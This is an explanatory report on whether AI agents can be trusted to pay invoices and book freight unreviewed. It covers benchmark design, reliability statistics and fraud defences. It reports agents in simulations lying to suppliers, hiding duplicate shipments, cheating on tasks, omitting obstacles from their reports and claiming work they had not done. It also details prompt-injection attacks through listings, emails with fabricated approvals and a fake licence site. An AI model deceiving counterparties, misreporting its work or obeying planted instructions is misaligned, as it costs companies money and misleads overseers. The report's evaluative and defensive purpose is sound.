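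The longer-term claim has a questionable baseline. C.H. Robinson reports that productivity has risen by more than 60% since the end of 2022 in both its North American truck business and its international freight business. In January 2026 Bozeman put the gain at more than 40%, according to McKinsey. The rapid recent growth fits the spread of the agents, but 2022 was the end of a freight boom. Adjusted gross profit from truckload shipping, roughly what remains after paying the carriers, fell by a third the next year. A broker that hired for a boom may have more staff than it needs when the boom ends, and cutting the extra jobs raises productivity without any AI.

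Having fewer employees doesn't guarantee lower costs either. In the second quarter of 2026, C.H. Robinson's average headcount was 10.8% lower than a year earlier, but its personnel expenses rose 0.9%, mainly because of higher incentive pay. Operating expenses in its North American truck business rose 4.2%, and the company names higher claims expenses as one of the main causes.

Some booking errors, such as an agent giving a load to a thief, would add to claims expenses. Accidents and more valuable freight can also raise them, and C.H. Robinson doesn't link the increase to AI. In its international business, claims expenses fell in 2025. A breakdown of claims by whether a person or an agent made the booking would be much more informative than either total.

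### The saving from dropping final approval

An agent can save money by preparing work faster, and a company can save more by letting that work take effect without sign-off. Neither the claims in the table nor C.H. Robinson's filings show how much of any saving comes from dropping final approval.

Coupa's $2,000 probably comes entirely from preparation, since the agent doesn't appear to release payments itself. Deloitte's figure probably includes both kinds of saving, because Deloitte doesn't separate the minutes saved finding codes and receipts from those saved on approval. C.H. Robinson's strategy chief, Arun Rajan, says the company's use of AI isn't about "taking people out of the process" (C.H. Robinson, 2026), but its agents seem to send quotes without anyone approving the price.

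Dropping approval for payments probably saves little. If the treasurer at Coupa's customer spends 30 seconds on each of the 479 weekly payments, the review takes four hours. At $75 an hour, that costs $300 a week, compared with $2,000 for the preparation the agent has already taken over. The review costs $15,600 a year, so it pays for itself if it prevents the loss of two average payments in that time.

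For quotes and bookings, dropping approval mainly saves waiting time. Suppose an employee needs 30 seconds to approve a quote but takes ten minutes to get to it. Removing the approval saves the employee 30 seconds and the customer ten and a half minutes. C.H. Robinson could not return a quote in 32 seconds if it had to wait for a signature, so some of its speed must come from having no approval step. How much that speed is worth depends on how many customers would have gone elsewhere while waiting.

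project44 is well placed to measure the difference, because the same customer can use its agent first with approval and later without. It reports reductions of up to 75% in the time needed to find carriers and 70% in manual coordination, but doesn't separate customers that approve each deal from those that don't. If the same customers got equally good rates before and after they dropped approval, the 4.1% saving would come from the agent's analysis and bidding, and they could keep the approval at little cost.

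A company can also run this test itself. An agent would prepare every payment or booking below a modest limit, and software would randomly hold half of them for a person's approval. The company would then compare the two halves on staff hours, late deliveries, missed discounts, corrections and money lost. Because the agent prepares everything in both halves, any difference beyond chance would come from the approval. Serious losses are rare, so the test might need many months to show that dropping approval was safe as well as cheaper.

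## Testing whether an agent is reliable enough to act unreviewed

Before a company lets an agent pay suppliers or book trucks without approval, it needs to know how often the agent will be wrong. It can learn a lot without risking money by testing the agent on old cases with known correct outcomes. It can then run the agent alongside the existing process, without authority to act, and compare their results.

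### Building a test from past cases

The jam maker could take its test cases from last year's invoices and bookings, but a random sample would contain few difficult ones. If 2% of deliveries arrive short, about four of 200 random invoices will be for short deliveries. The company should therefore sample exceptions separately, including duplicates, credit notes and suppliers with similar names, and then weight the results by how often each kind of case occurs. Suppose the agent handles 99% of ordinary invoices and 70% of exceptions correctly. If one invoice in ten is an exception, the agent will be right on 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 70% = 96.1% of real invoices. Without weighting, a test made up half of exceptions would give 84.5%.

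In some cases the right action is to stop and ask. *APEX-Accounting* removed 24 such tasks, partly because a person would have had to answer the model's questions. A company should include tasks like these in its own test, because an agent that guesses when a document is missing isn't fit to work alone.

Accountants then decide the correct final state of the books for each case, before anyone sees the agent's answer. Ideally, two accountants do this separately and then compare answers. In *Beyond the AI Hype* (Hapke, Pu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three people classified the same bank transactions, and on 10.4% of the transactions no two people in the group chose the same account. If the jam maker's accountants disagree like this, the company needs a clearer rule for choosing accounts before it can mark an agent's answer right or wrong.

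Rare problems may not appear in last year's records, so the company has to invent some test cases. Tumpati and colleagues had people write the business scenarios, accounting policies and deliberate contradictions for *FinBalance*. Software then combined these into new sets of documents and calculated the correct entries for each.

The answer key also needs a list of forbidden changes. Otherwise an agent can pass by making the right change along with several wrong ones. For the 96 parts that arrived when the supplier billed for 100, and a company that holds the whole invoice until someone recounts, the key might look like this:

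| Required at the end | Forbidden |
|---|---|
| The invoice is in the system once, under the right supplier | A second copy of the invoice |
| The invoice is on hold because of the quantity | Any payment, or a release of the hold |
| The dock has a request for a recount | A change to the receipt from 96 to 100 |
| The supplier has a request for a delivery date | Closing the order, or editing the supplier's bank details |

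For a freight booking, the required state might be one load booked with one vetted carrier, on the right date and below the price ceiling. Someone has to play the carrier in the test, because a recording of an old phone call can't respond to a new offer.

The company runs every case several times, restoring the systems to the same starting state before each run. It should also check the test itself by confirming that a replay of the correct steps scores 100% and an agent that does nothing scores zero.

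### CFAgentBench

*CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026) tests agents on construction finance, where records are unusually messy. The same subcontractor can appear under four ID numbers and three spellings. The test has 35 simulated applications, including accounting systems, bank portals, payroll, email and document storage. Most of them share the books of one fictional company. The designers recorded every intended discrepancy between the systems and treat any other mismatch as a bug.

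Srivastava wrote 1,014 task descriptions, but the main results come from the 40 that were ready to run. In one, the agent has to find an emailed invoice for $14,350, match it to a commitment in the project software, create a draft bill in the accounting system, draft an email asking the project manager to approve it, and then stop.

After each attempt, software compares the applications with their starting state. It first checks for calls to restricted tools, such as those that post a bill, release payroll or start a bank transfer. An attempt scores zero if it includes even one such call, even if the payment would have been correct, or if it makes a forbidden change. The software then checks that every required change was made and that the agent's reply contains the facts the task asked for.

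The payment rule reflects Srivastava's view that a person should approve every movement of money, however good the software is. Twenty-six of the 40 tasks include a restricted step, and none of the models moved money. But the instructions said that calling a payment tool would fail the task, so this result shows that the models can follow a clear instruction but doesn't test whether they can judge when a payment is correct. To test an agent that will pay alone, a company would need a simulated bank where the correct payment passes and a wrong amount, date or payee fails.

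Each of three models attempted each task five times:

| Model | Attempts passed | Tasks passed five times out of five |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54% | 40% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 30% |

These figures are rough because they come from only 40 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's 67% runs from 51% to 79%, so the ranking could easily change. All three models are also well behind the best models of late 2026, and Srivastava acknowledges that a leading model might pass the whole test. Srivastava works for Beiing Human, a company with customers in construction finance, and so has a commercial interest in showing that the field needs special tests and controls.

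In an early version of the test, the models had to reach every tool through one general command. One model tried to call the tools by their real names and scored near zero until Srivastava changed the set-up. A company should therefore test the exact combination of model, tools and instructions it plans to use. Repeating the test is cheap. All 600 attempts cost $5.14, and Srivastava estimates that 200 attempts with Claude Opus 4.8 would cost about $57.

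### What repeated attempts show

The share of tasks that an agent completes correctly in every one of *k* attempts is called pass^k. DeepSeek's pass^1 is 67% and its pass^5 is 38%. If it had the same 67% chance on every attempt at every task, independently of the others, its pass^5 would be

*0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67 = 0.135, or about 14%.*

If DeepSeek had the same 67% chance of passing each of the 40 tasks, it would be expected to pass five or six of them in all five runs, but it passed 15. It also failed three tasks in all five runs, when the chance of even one such task would be only about one in seven. Its failures therefore cluster in certain tasks, which raises pass^5, the share of tasks passed in all five runs. In an extreme case, an agent that always passes half the tasks and passes the other half 34% of the time still averages 67%, but its pass^5 is just over 50%.

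Grouping Srivastava's results for DeepSeek by type of task shows where the failures are:

| Type of task | Tasks | Attempts passed | Tasks passed every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking payroll certificates | 6 | 30 of 30 | 6 |
| Recording subcontractors' unbilled work | 6 | 29 of 30 | 5 |
| Updating cost forecasts | 8 | 31 of 40 | 2 |
| Drafting bills to project owners | 6 | 11 of 30 | 0 |
| Copying approved invoices between systems | 6 | 9 of 30 | 0 |
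| Holding payments to vendors with expired insurance | 5 | 9 of 25 | 0 |
| Three single tasks | 3 | 14 of 15 | 2 |

The type of task explains almost the whole gap. If DeepSeek had a fixed success rate for each type and its failures within a type were independent, it would pass about 16 tasks every time, close to the actual 15.

Based on these results, a company could consider letting this agent check payroll certificates while keeping it away from insurance holds. The company shouldn't trust the two cost forecasts that passed every time more than the other six, because an agent that succeeds on 31 of 40 attempts will, by luck, pass about two tasks in eight on every attempt.

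How much effort a type of task takes a person is a poor guide to whether an agent can safely do it without review. A person can place an insurance hold in less than five minutes, but none of the three models did so reliably on any of the five insurance-hold tasks.

Newer models also tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on finding exact figures in scanned US Treasury records. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 64.8% of attempts. It solved 45.7% of tasks in all three attempts, compared with the 27% expected if failures were independent, and 81.4% in at least one of the three. A vendor could truthfully quote any of these figures, but the 81.4% doesn't help a company that pays each invoice only once.

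The agents often repeated their mistakes exactly. In 72 of the 700 combinations of agent and task, the agent gave the same wrong number all three times. On one page a faint 8 looked like a 6, and 16 of 30 attempts gave the figure with the 6, although the table's totals showed it had to be an 8. Running an agent twice and accepting any answer it repeats would miss these errors, but adding up the column would catch many of them.

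Pass^5 measures consistency, but a company also needs to know how many errors to expect in a week's work. That depends on the success rate for a single attempt and the number of cases. If each payment has a 99.9% chance of being right, a batch of 171, the average size in Coupa's announcement, has about a 16% chance of containing at least one error.

### Why accounting tests disagree

DualEntry and Digits, which both sell AI accounting software, tested general-purpose models on accounting work in 2026. DualEntry concluded that a person still has to review everything the models do, while Digits announced that the models now beat human accountants.

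DualEntry's accounting test has 101 tasks, from choosing an account to closing the month. In one task, the model has to choose the account for a $450 payment to Staples (Accounting Today, *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*). Software marks each answer right or wrong. In March, GPT-5.4 had the highest score of 19 models, 77.3% (Bacudo, 2026, *GPT-5.4 tops AI accounting test but errors remain high*). By August, Grok 4.5 had the highest score of 42 models, 84.2% (Abaza, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)*).

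One task is worth about a percentage point, so Grok's one-point lead over Claude Fable 5 means little. The published scores for older models are also unreliable. DualEntry's finance chief, Chun, reports 39.8% for GPT-4, while Accounting Today reports a low of 19.8%. Abaza found that newer versions can do worse. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.2%, Opus 4.8 75.3% and Opus 5 72.3%. So a company should repeat its own test before it accepts a new model, even one its vendor calls an upgrade.

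The average also hides large differences between tasks. A DualEntry engineer told Accounting Today that a model could score 92% on choosing accounts for bank charges but only 30–40% on writing complete journal entries. Chun found the models weakest at bank reconciliation and month-end close.

Digits tested only the choice of account for each transaction. In January, Hapke and colleagues reported that no general-purpose model got more than 73% of 17,792 transactions right. They also hired 12 accountants and final-year accounting students, who classified 2,000 of the transactions and got 79.1% right. Later in the year, five models beat the human score on a set of 2,000 transactions, according to Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*. The best model scored 81%, or 87% with added tools and business context.

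If the human score was still 79.1%, the best model without tools beat it by only about two points. The humans were also at a disadvantage. They saw a short description, an amount and a list of accounts, and took about 34 seconds per transaction. They couldn't open the invoice, ask a manager or see how the business had recorded earlier transactions with the same supplier. An accountant with access to the records would probably have done better. Digits reports 97.8% for its own product, which uses each business's history, but Digits ran that test itself.

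*APEX-Accounting* is a more demanding test. Its 160 tasks come with the files of ten invented companies, and a model has to find the information it needs in them. Claude Fable 5 met 56.4% of the grading criteria, but met all of a task's criteria in only 9.5% of attempts. No model passed more than 2.6% of the tasks in all eight attempts, and no model ever fully solved 93 of the tasks. Independent experts who worked through 20 tasks from scratch agreed with the answer key on 19.

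These experts therefore did far better than the models, though the sample was small. The gap exaggerates the models' weakness on ordinary work, because the designers chose the sets of tasks that earlier models found hardest from 599 candidate tasks, many of which the models had scored well on.

Narrow tests can make agents look more reliable than they are on real work. *When Agents Fail to Act* (Huang, Malwe and Wang, 2026) tested agents on 1,980 synthetic cases of reading an invoice and reconciling it with a database, all following the same few steps. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, got all of them right. *Finch* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 172 workflows taken from real companies' spreadsheets and emails, and the newer GPT-5.1 Pro passed only 38.4% of them.

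| Test | Task | Best model | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Reconcile synthetic invoices | 100% | Not measured |
| DualEntry, August 2026 | 101 short accounting tasks | 84.2% | Not measured |
| Digits | Choose an account from little information | 81%, or 87% with tools | 79.1% in the January edition |
| Dong and colleagues | Workflows from real companies | 38.4% | Not measured |
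| *APEX-Accounting* | Difficult month-end tasks with full files | 9.5% | Experts matched the key on 19 of 20 tasks |

None of these scores can replace a company's own test. A jam maker whose invoices nearly all have a purchase order might get results near the top of the table, while a law firm that advances costs for its clients could get results near the bottom.

### Trials that last for months

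Tests of single tasks don't show what happens when an agent builds on its own work. In AccountingBench, a 2025 test of monthly closes by the research group Penrose, small errors grew into large ones over the year. According to Public Accountant, models sometimes recorded transactions before understanding the source data, struggled to correct them, and eventually stopped trying. The models looked nearly ready after one month, so a company should test an agent on several month-end closes in a row.

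Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run businesses, uses a longer simulation called *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent gets $500 and a year to make money from a vending machine. It chooses the stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers by email. Some suppliers cheat or go out of business. Scores vary a lot between runs of the same model, so Andon Labs averages several runs.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) ranks GPT-6 Astra first in its September results, with an average of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the older Opus 5. All of them earned a good return on a $500 investment, but the score doesn't show how.

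Opus 5.5, for example, took the prices it had paid, cut them by about a fifth and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers and kept goods it had never been charged for. Grok 4.7 refused most customer refunds and wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Andon Labs counted a false price as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or had clearly made the number up.

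An agent that haggles with carriers or handles supplier credits would have similar opportunities to deceive. If a company judges it only on money saved, inventing a competing quote looks like good negotiating. The list of forbidden changes should cover false statements and unreported supplier errors, and someone should read a sample of the agent's emails.

Models can also recognise a simulation as a test, and this problem grows as they improve. In November Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th on Vending-Bench 2, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper that described it. It suspected that complaints and supplier failures were staged, placed small orders and missed out on wholesale prices. The suspicion seems to have lowered its score. A model could also behave better when it suspects a test, which would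 make it look more reliable than it is.

Real businesses avoid some of this artificiality. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with real money. Each business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card, and the agents ran them for 77 hours without human help, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. All 15 lost money:

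| Model | Sales | Total loss | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $1,282 | $256 |

The agents' losses over three days are weak evidence about their ability, since most new businesses would lose money in that time. The result does show a problem with the scoring, because GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending the least, without selling anything. A payables agent could likewise avoid every wrong payment by putting every invoice on hold. A company's test should separately report wrong actions, correct actions and cases left for a person.

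Anthropic's Project Vend, in which an agent ran a real shop, lasted much longer. In the first phase, the agent could find suppliers and handle requests, but it lost money through mistakes and overly generous discounts, according to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026). The second phase went better, but Anthropic had introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and new roles together, so nobody can tell which of them helped. A company that wants to know whether a tighter rule or a better model reduced its errors has to change them one at a time.

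### Why an agent's own report is not a check

An agent's own report is an unreliable check on its work because it comes from the same process that may have made the mistake. If the agent has misread an 8 as a 6, it will report the wrong figure as correct.

Agents also report work that they haven't done. Huang and colleagues inspected 200 failures by small, older models. In about 68% of them, the model replied without ever using the tool it needed. In one case, the model stated an invoice's payment amount without looking it up in the database. Stronger models made this kind of error far less often, but the reply reads the same whether or not the model did the work.

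Some agents break the rules to finish a task. The security startup Gray Swan (December 2026), in *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measured how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These scenarios didn't involve supplier payments, so the results don't mean Grok would cheat on half of a company's invoices. But the rates vary so widely between models that the choice of model could matter more than any instruction. Even 0.8% would be a lot for payments. At the 479 payments a week estimated earlier for Coupa's customer, it would mean about four cases weekly.

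An agent's report on its work can also mislead by leaving something out. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the two models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table, so a model that rarely cheats can still give an incomplete account of its work.

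For the jam maker, the missing file might be a goods receipt. If the agent reports "all 40 invoices processed" without mentioning that it couldn't open two receipts, a manager has no reason to investigate. The check has to use records the agent can't edit, such as the bank's list of payments, the dock's own count and a log of every tool the agent used. Software can compare these with the required and forbidden changes. The agent's report is still useful for finding out why it did something.

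Using a second model to mark the answers isn't fully reliable. Tambi and colleagues gave an AI judge the correct figures, and it still passed 32 wrong answers, most of them off by one digit. A simple program rejected them by checking whether each number fell within a narrow range.

### Running the agent beside the existing process

An agent that passes tests on old cases can move to a parallel run. It receives the same live invoices and emails as the staff, but its postings and payments go into a copy of the books. The staff work as before and shouldn't see the agent's answers, because they may copy them. When the agent and the staff disagree, an accountant who doesn't know which answer came from the agent decides who was right. The accountant should also check a sample of cases where they agree, because both may have missed the same duplicate invoice.

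How long the run should last depends on how rare errors have to be. If an agent makes no errors in *n* independent cases, then with 95% confidence

*true error rate < about 3 ÷ n.*

Five correct attempts out of five are therefore weak evidence of reliability, while 300 correct cases out of 300 support an error rate below 1%. Under the assumptions in the earlier calculation, Coupa's customer could tolerate about one wrong payment in 1,000. To show that its agent was that reliable, it would need about 3,000 payments without an error, or just over six weeks of work. With one error, it would need about 4,700 payments in total.

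Because failures cluster, the company has to apply this rule to each type of case. If 2% of the 479 weekly payments involve a short delivery, there are fewer than ten such cases a week, and collecting 300 would take more than seven months. The company could reasonably let the agent pay ordinary matched invoices without review after six weeks while staff keep approving payments for short deliveries, or it could reach 300 sooner by adding old and invented cases.

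The parallel run should also cover at least three month-end closes, with the agent starting each month from its own earlier balances. If staff correct its books every month, the company can't tell whether errors would build up as they did in AccountingBench.

A parallel run can't show how suppliers and carriers will react to the agent, because they never receive its emails or offers. Much of the risk in booking shipments lies in the negotiation, so the company could let the agent negotiate with a few familiar carriers while a person confirms each deal. Deliberate attacks need separate tests, since weeks of invoices may not include a forged one.

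## Guarding against fraud and planted instructions

Much payment fraud against companies consists of plausible requests for money. A criminal may send an invoice for goods the company never ordered, or take over a supplier's email account and ask for payments to go to a new bank account. These tricks worked on people long before AI, and they can also reach an agent that handles invoices.

The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), a US body for corporate finance staff, has surveyed organisations about payments fraud every year since 2005. AFP (2026) found that 76% of respondents experienced attempted or actual fraud in 2025. The share was 79% in 2024 and 80% in 2023, according to Digital Transactions' *76% of U.S. Companies Were Subjected to Fraud in 2025* (2026).

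The 76% includes failed attempts and a lot of cheque fraud, which has little to do with agents. It comes from 465 treasury staff among AFP's members and prospective members, whose employers may not be typical of US companies. Among organisations that faced fraud, 48% of those with revenue below $1 billion and 66% of larger ones lost money.

About three-quarters of the affected organisations encountered email fraud, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or an executive. A third encountered altered bank transfer instructions, and 26% encountered invoice fraud. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center puts 2025 losses from business email fraud at $3 billion. Most of that money was sent by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop.

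One company sent three payments totalling $150,000 after a routine-looking request from a trusted supplier, and recovered only $915, according to AFP's *The 2026 Payments Fraud Outlook* (2026). In another case from the survey, a criminal took over a supplier's mailbox and sent invoices that passed every approval step. The company entered the criminal's bank details before its treasury could confirm them. The approvers' sign-off added no protection because the documents they checked came from the criminal.

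Forgery is also getting easier. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of more than a million emails that showed signs of generative AI use. The sender posed as the target company's chief executive and asked accounts payable to transfer nearly $50,000, supporting the request with a fabricated invoice and email thread.

### Why an agent changes the problem

An agent may read text in a stranger's email that a human clerk never sees, because an email can contain one version for display and another in plain text. Daniel Rapp of the security firm Proofpoint says in TechRepublic's *Scammers Are Targeting AI Agents* that the two versions were completely different in some recent attacks.

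An agent may also combine duties that a company normally keeps separate. At the jam maker, a criminal who wants to redirect a payment has to fool both the clerk who edits the vendor master and the treasurer who releases the money. If one agent does both jobs, the criminal has to fool it only once.

An agent can then repeat the mistake quickly. Suppose a criminal finds wording that persuades the jam maker's agent to change a supplier's bank account, and sends it overnight in the names of 40 suppliers. If each is due $8,400, the next batch of payments could send $336,000 to the criminal. If several clerks handled the requests, they probably wouldn't all make the same mistake, and one might mention to a colleague that many suppliers were asking to change accounts at once.

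A wrong payment may also be hard to spot. Davis (2026) points out in *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money* that an agent can leave a clean-looking record of it. Davis writes for Eftsure, which sells payment verification.

Automating payments can make some fraud checks more reliable. In several of AFP's cases, staff skipped the callback or confirmed the new bank details in the same email thread that had requested the change. Software that refuses to activate an account without a callback record will apply that rule even when staff are busy.

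### False facts and planted instructions

An agent can be defrauded while doing its normal job, for example by updating a supplier's bank details after a fraudster's email about a change of bank. In prompt injection, the agent instead follows instructions planted by an outsider, such as an instruction in an invoice to treat it as already approved.

Fraud and planted instructions need different remedies. Software can look for commands in a document, but a false bank account number looks like any other. To find out that it is false, the company needs evidence from outside the email that supplied it.

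Many attacks fall between the two. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email contains no suspicious command, and if the approval is real, the agent should act on the request.

They tested this with 4,200 pairs of emails. The emails in each pair were identical except for one clause, which in one version claimed an authority the user hadn't given. Two of Meta's tools for detecting prompt injection scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The tools saw only the email, and probably no reader could have done well without knowing what the user had authorised.

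### The test of Google's payment protocol

Google's AP2 protocol attaches signed records of the owner's approval to an agent's purchases. In *Whispers of Wealth* (January 2026), Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta tested whether planted text could influence a purchase without breaking the signatures.

The researchers built a small shopping system of four agents, which represented the shopper, the merchant, the payment processor and the service that stores customers' payment details. All four ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025. The shopper always asked for outdoor basketball shoes, and all the data was invented.

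| Condition | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary product listings | 10 | No irrelevant product came first |
| An instruction planted in one listing | 10 | That product came first every time |
| A malicious user seeking other customers' data | 10 | The system exposed data twice and partly tried to retrieve it three more times |

In six of the ten trials with a planted instruction, the winning product clearly contradicted the shopper's preferences. In the other four it was a partial match, so it is harder to tell how much the planted text, rather than ordinary relevance, helped it win. Ten trials are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since a true rate of 74% would still produce ten successes in ten trials about 5% of the time.

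The test measured product rankings and exposed data, not completed payments. In the version of AP2 that Debi and colleagues used, the shopper must approve the basket and the payment, so an attentive shopper could still reject the wrong shoes. An owner who has only approved limits in advance doesn't have that safeguard.

A valid signature doesn't help here because the agent reads the listings, chooses a product and fills in the purchase record before anyone signs. Suppose the jam maker lets an agent spend up to $500 on lids from either of two approved suppliers. One supplier plants text in its listing that leads the agent to buy its lids for $490, although the other offers the same lids for $410. The supplier, the price and the signature all pass the checks, and the jam maker pays $80 too much.

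In this case the limits keep the loss small. To prevent any loss, Debi and colleagues recommend filtering outside content before the model reads it and having software outside the model check each sensitive action. They tested their own prototype, not a commercial service. According to *SoK*, a survey of security in agent payments by Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), AP2 had no widely adopted reference implementation in early 2026.

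### Whether anyone can fully prevent prompt injection

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. They imagine a genuine request and an identical message from an attacker, where nothing the agent can verify would reveal the attack. Because the agent has the same information in both cases, it must act with the same probability in both.

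For example, the jam maker might receive 50 emails a year announcing new bank details, 49 genuine and one a perfect forgery. An agent that accepts 90% of them has a 90% chance of accepting the forgery. If it accepts only 10%, that risk falls to 10%, but it also rejects about 44 genuine requests. A better model would face the same trade-off if nothing in the emails distinguishes the forgery from the genuine requests.

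Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also show that real models are easy to fool with false context. They had one AI model write emails to an email assistant whose user had asked it only to read and summarise. The attacking model could revise each attempt up to 15 times, in three separate series. It got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. Most of the successful emails included fabricated evidence that the user had already agreed.

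The best of these emails also worked on other developers' models without further changes. They succeeded 63.3% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. A company therefore can't assume that a second agent from a different developer will catch what the first one missed.

The attacker had advantages that a real criminal would often lack, including a copy of the assistant's instructions and dozens of attempts. The assistant was also sending emails, which a developer may guard less carefully than payments. But newer models are vulnerable too. *FrontierBreach*, a test based on office tasks by the security firm PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. Sublime Security, which like PromptArmor sells protection against prompt injection, describes it in *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents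 and tools* as a risk to manage, with no complete technical solution at present.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian themselves offer the best reply to the argument, acknowledging that an agent can resolve the ambiguity by consulting the user, checking outside records or verifying the sender's identity cryptographically. Their proof doesn't show that there will always be two situations the agent can't tell apart, because that depends on what the agent can verify. For example, the jam maker can tell the genuine request from the forgery by phoning the jar supplier.

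They respond that an attacker can invent unlimited false contexts, while each verification method covers only some of them. This is a serious problem for a general assistant that handles anything a user might receive by email. It matters less in accounts payable, where payment depends on a few claims, mainly that the company ordered the goods, that they arrived and that the account belongs to the supplier. The company can hold the invoice until it has outside evidence for each claim. A broker with an unknown carrier on the phone has less time to gather such evidence.

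The argument is convincing as a claim about models, and it shows that companies shouldn't rely on the model to recognise fraud from the message alone. But it doesn't rule out that companies could prevent most of the resulting losses.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals have begun to plant instructions aimed at agents that can make payments. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the security company Zscaler, describes a fraudulent website that posed as software documentation. Hidden text told visiting agents that they needed to buy a $3 licence to finish their task. Zscaler sent an agent to the site with each of 26 models, using simulated money and no spending limit. The agent paid with four of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

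OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, says Zscaler's findings involved financial losses. Zscaler's report doesn't establish this. The criminals' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier attacks. The site also offered the fake licence to human developers, so even a payment of the right size wouldn't prove that an agent had sent it.

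*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that Sublime Security observed in October 2026. The emails contained invoices for about $88,000 and mostly went to financial controllers. They posed as messages from the company's founders or chief executive, and included a fabricated email thread and a discount that was about to expire. They also contained hidden instructions for any agent that read the mailbox, so a single email could target both the controller and the controller's software.

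There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a company's own agent paying a fraudster. The nearest known loss is the Lobstar Wilde transfer, but that gift was so large because of a software fault, not because of the stranger's story. Tests have produced many simulated losses. The OECD's *Microsoft's AI Agents in Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists one such test as a hazard because nobody had documented any actual harm.

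The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring. Few companies seem to let agents release supplier payments, so criminals have had few chances. A company that lost money through an attack on its own agent might also report it as ordinary email fraud, since AFP's list of fraud sources has no category for such attacks.

### Five defences and what they leave

The frauds in AFP's survey and the planted instructions in these tests require several defences, because each defence stops a different part of an attack.

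| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Keep documents apart from instructions | Commands hidden in invoices and emails | False facts, such as a wrong account number |
| Deny the paying agent the power to change bank details | Redirected payments caused by fooling that agent | Changes by a person or another agent who has been fooled |
| Verify payees independently | Accounts that belong to someone else | Accounts in a convincingly similar name |
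| Use callbacks | Requests from a hijacked or fake email account | Cases where the contact details on file are also false |
| Delay first payments to new accounts | Frauds that come to light within a few days | Frauds that nobody notices until later |

One way to **separate documents from instructions** is to split the job in two. A model with no tools reads the invoice and returns only fixed fields, such as the supplier, invoice number and amount, and software rejects anything that doesn't fit. The agent that prepares the payment sees only those fields, so a command hidden in the invoice can't reach it.

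The split also makes the agent less useful. The jar supplier's email about a short delivery won't fit into fixed fields, and neither will a genuine approval from a manager. A company could let an agent read such emails and draft a proposal, but give it no power to carry the proposal out.

Training a model to resist planted instructions is a less dependable alternative. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared an ordinary Llama model with one trained this way. On 4,300 emails containing human-written attacks, neither model sent the email the attacker wanted, but the trained model reported only 54.6% of the attacks, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary one. On the emails that falsely claimed authority, the trained model sent unauthorised replies 88.2% of the time, compared with 54.0% for the ordinary one. A company that buys such a model should test whether it still warns staff about suspicious invoices.

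The paying agent should have no access to the vendor master, because it may disobey an instruction not to change the bank details stored there. In 100 of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test scenarios, a colleague's message asked the agent to do a permitted task and also to send an outside email, which it wasn't allowed to do. GPT-5.2 sent the email in 65% of cases. An explicit rule against sending it cut GPT-5.2's rate to 12% and the rates for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to zero.

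Denying the agent edit access to the vendor master works only if the payment software takes the account number from there and ignores the one on the invoice. The company also has to protect whoever can still edit the vendor master. Giving that access to a second agent that reads the same emails adds little protection, since wording that fools one agent may well fool the other.

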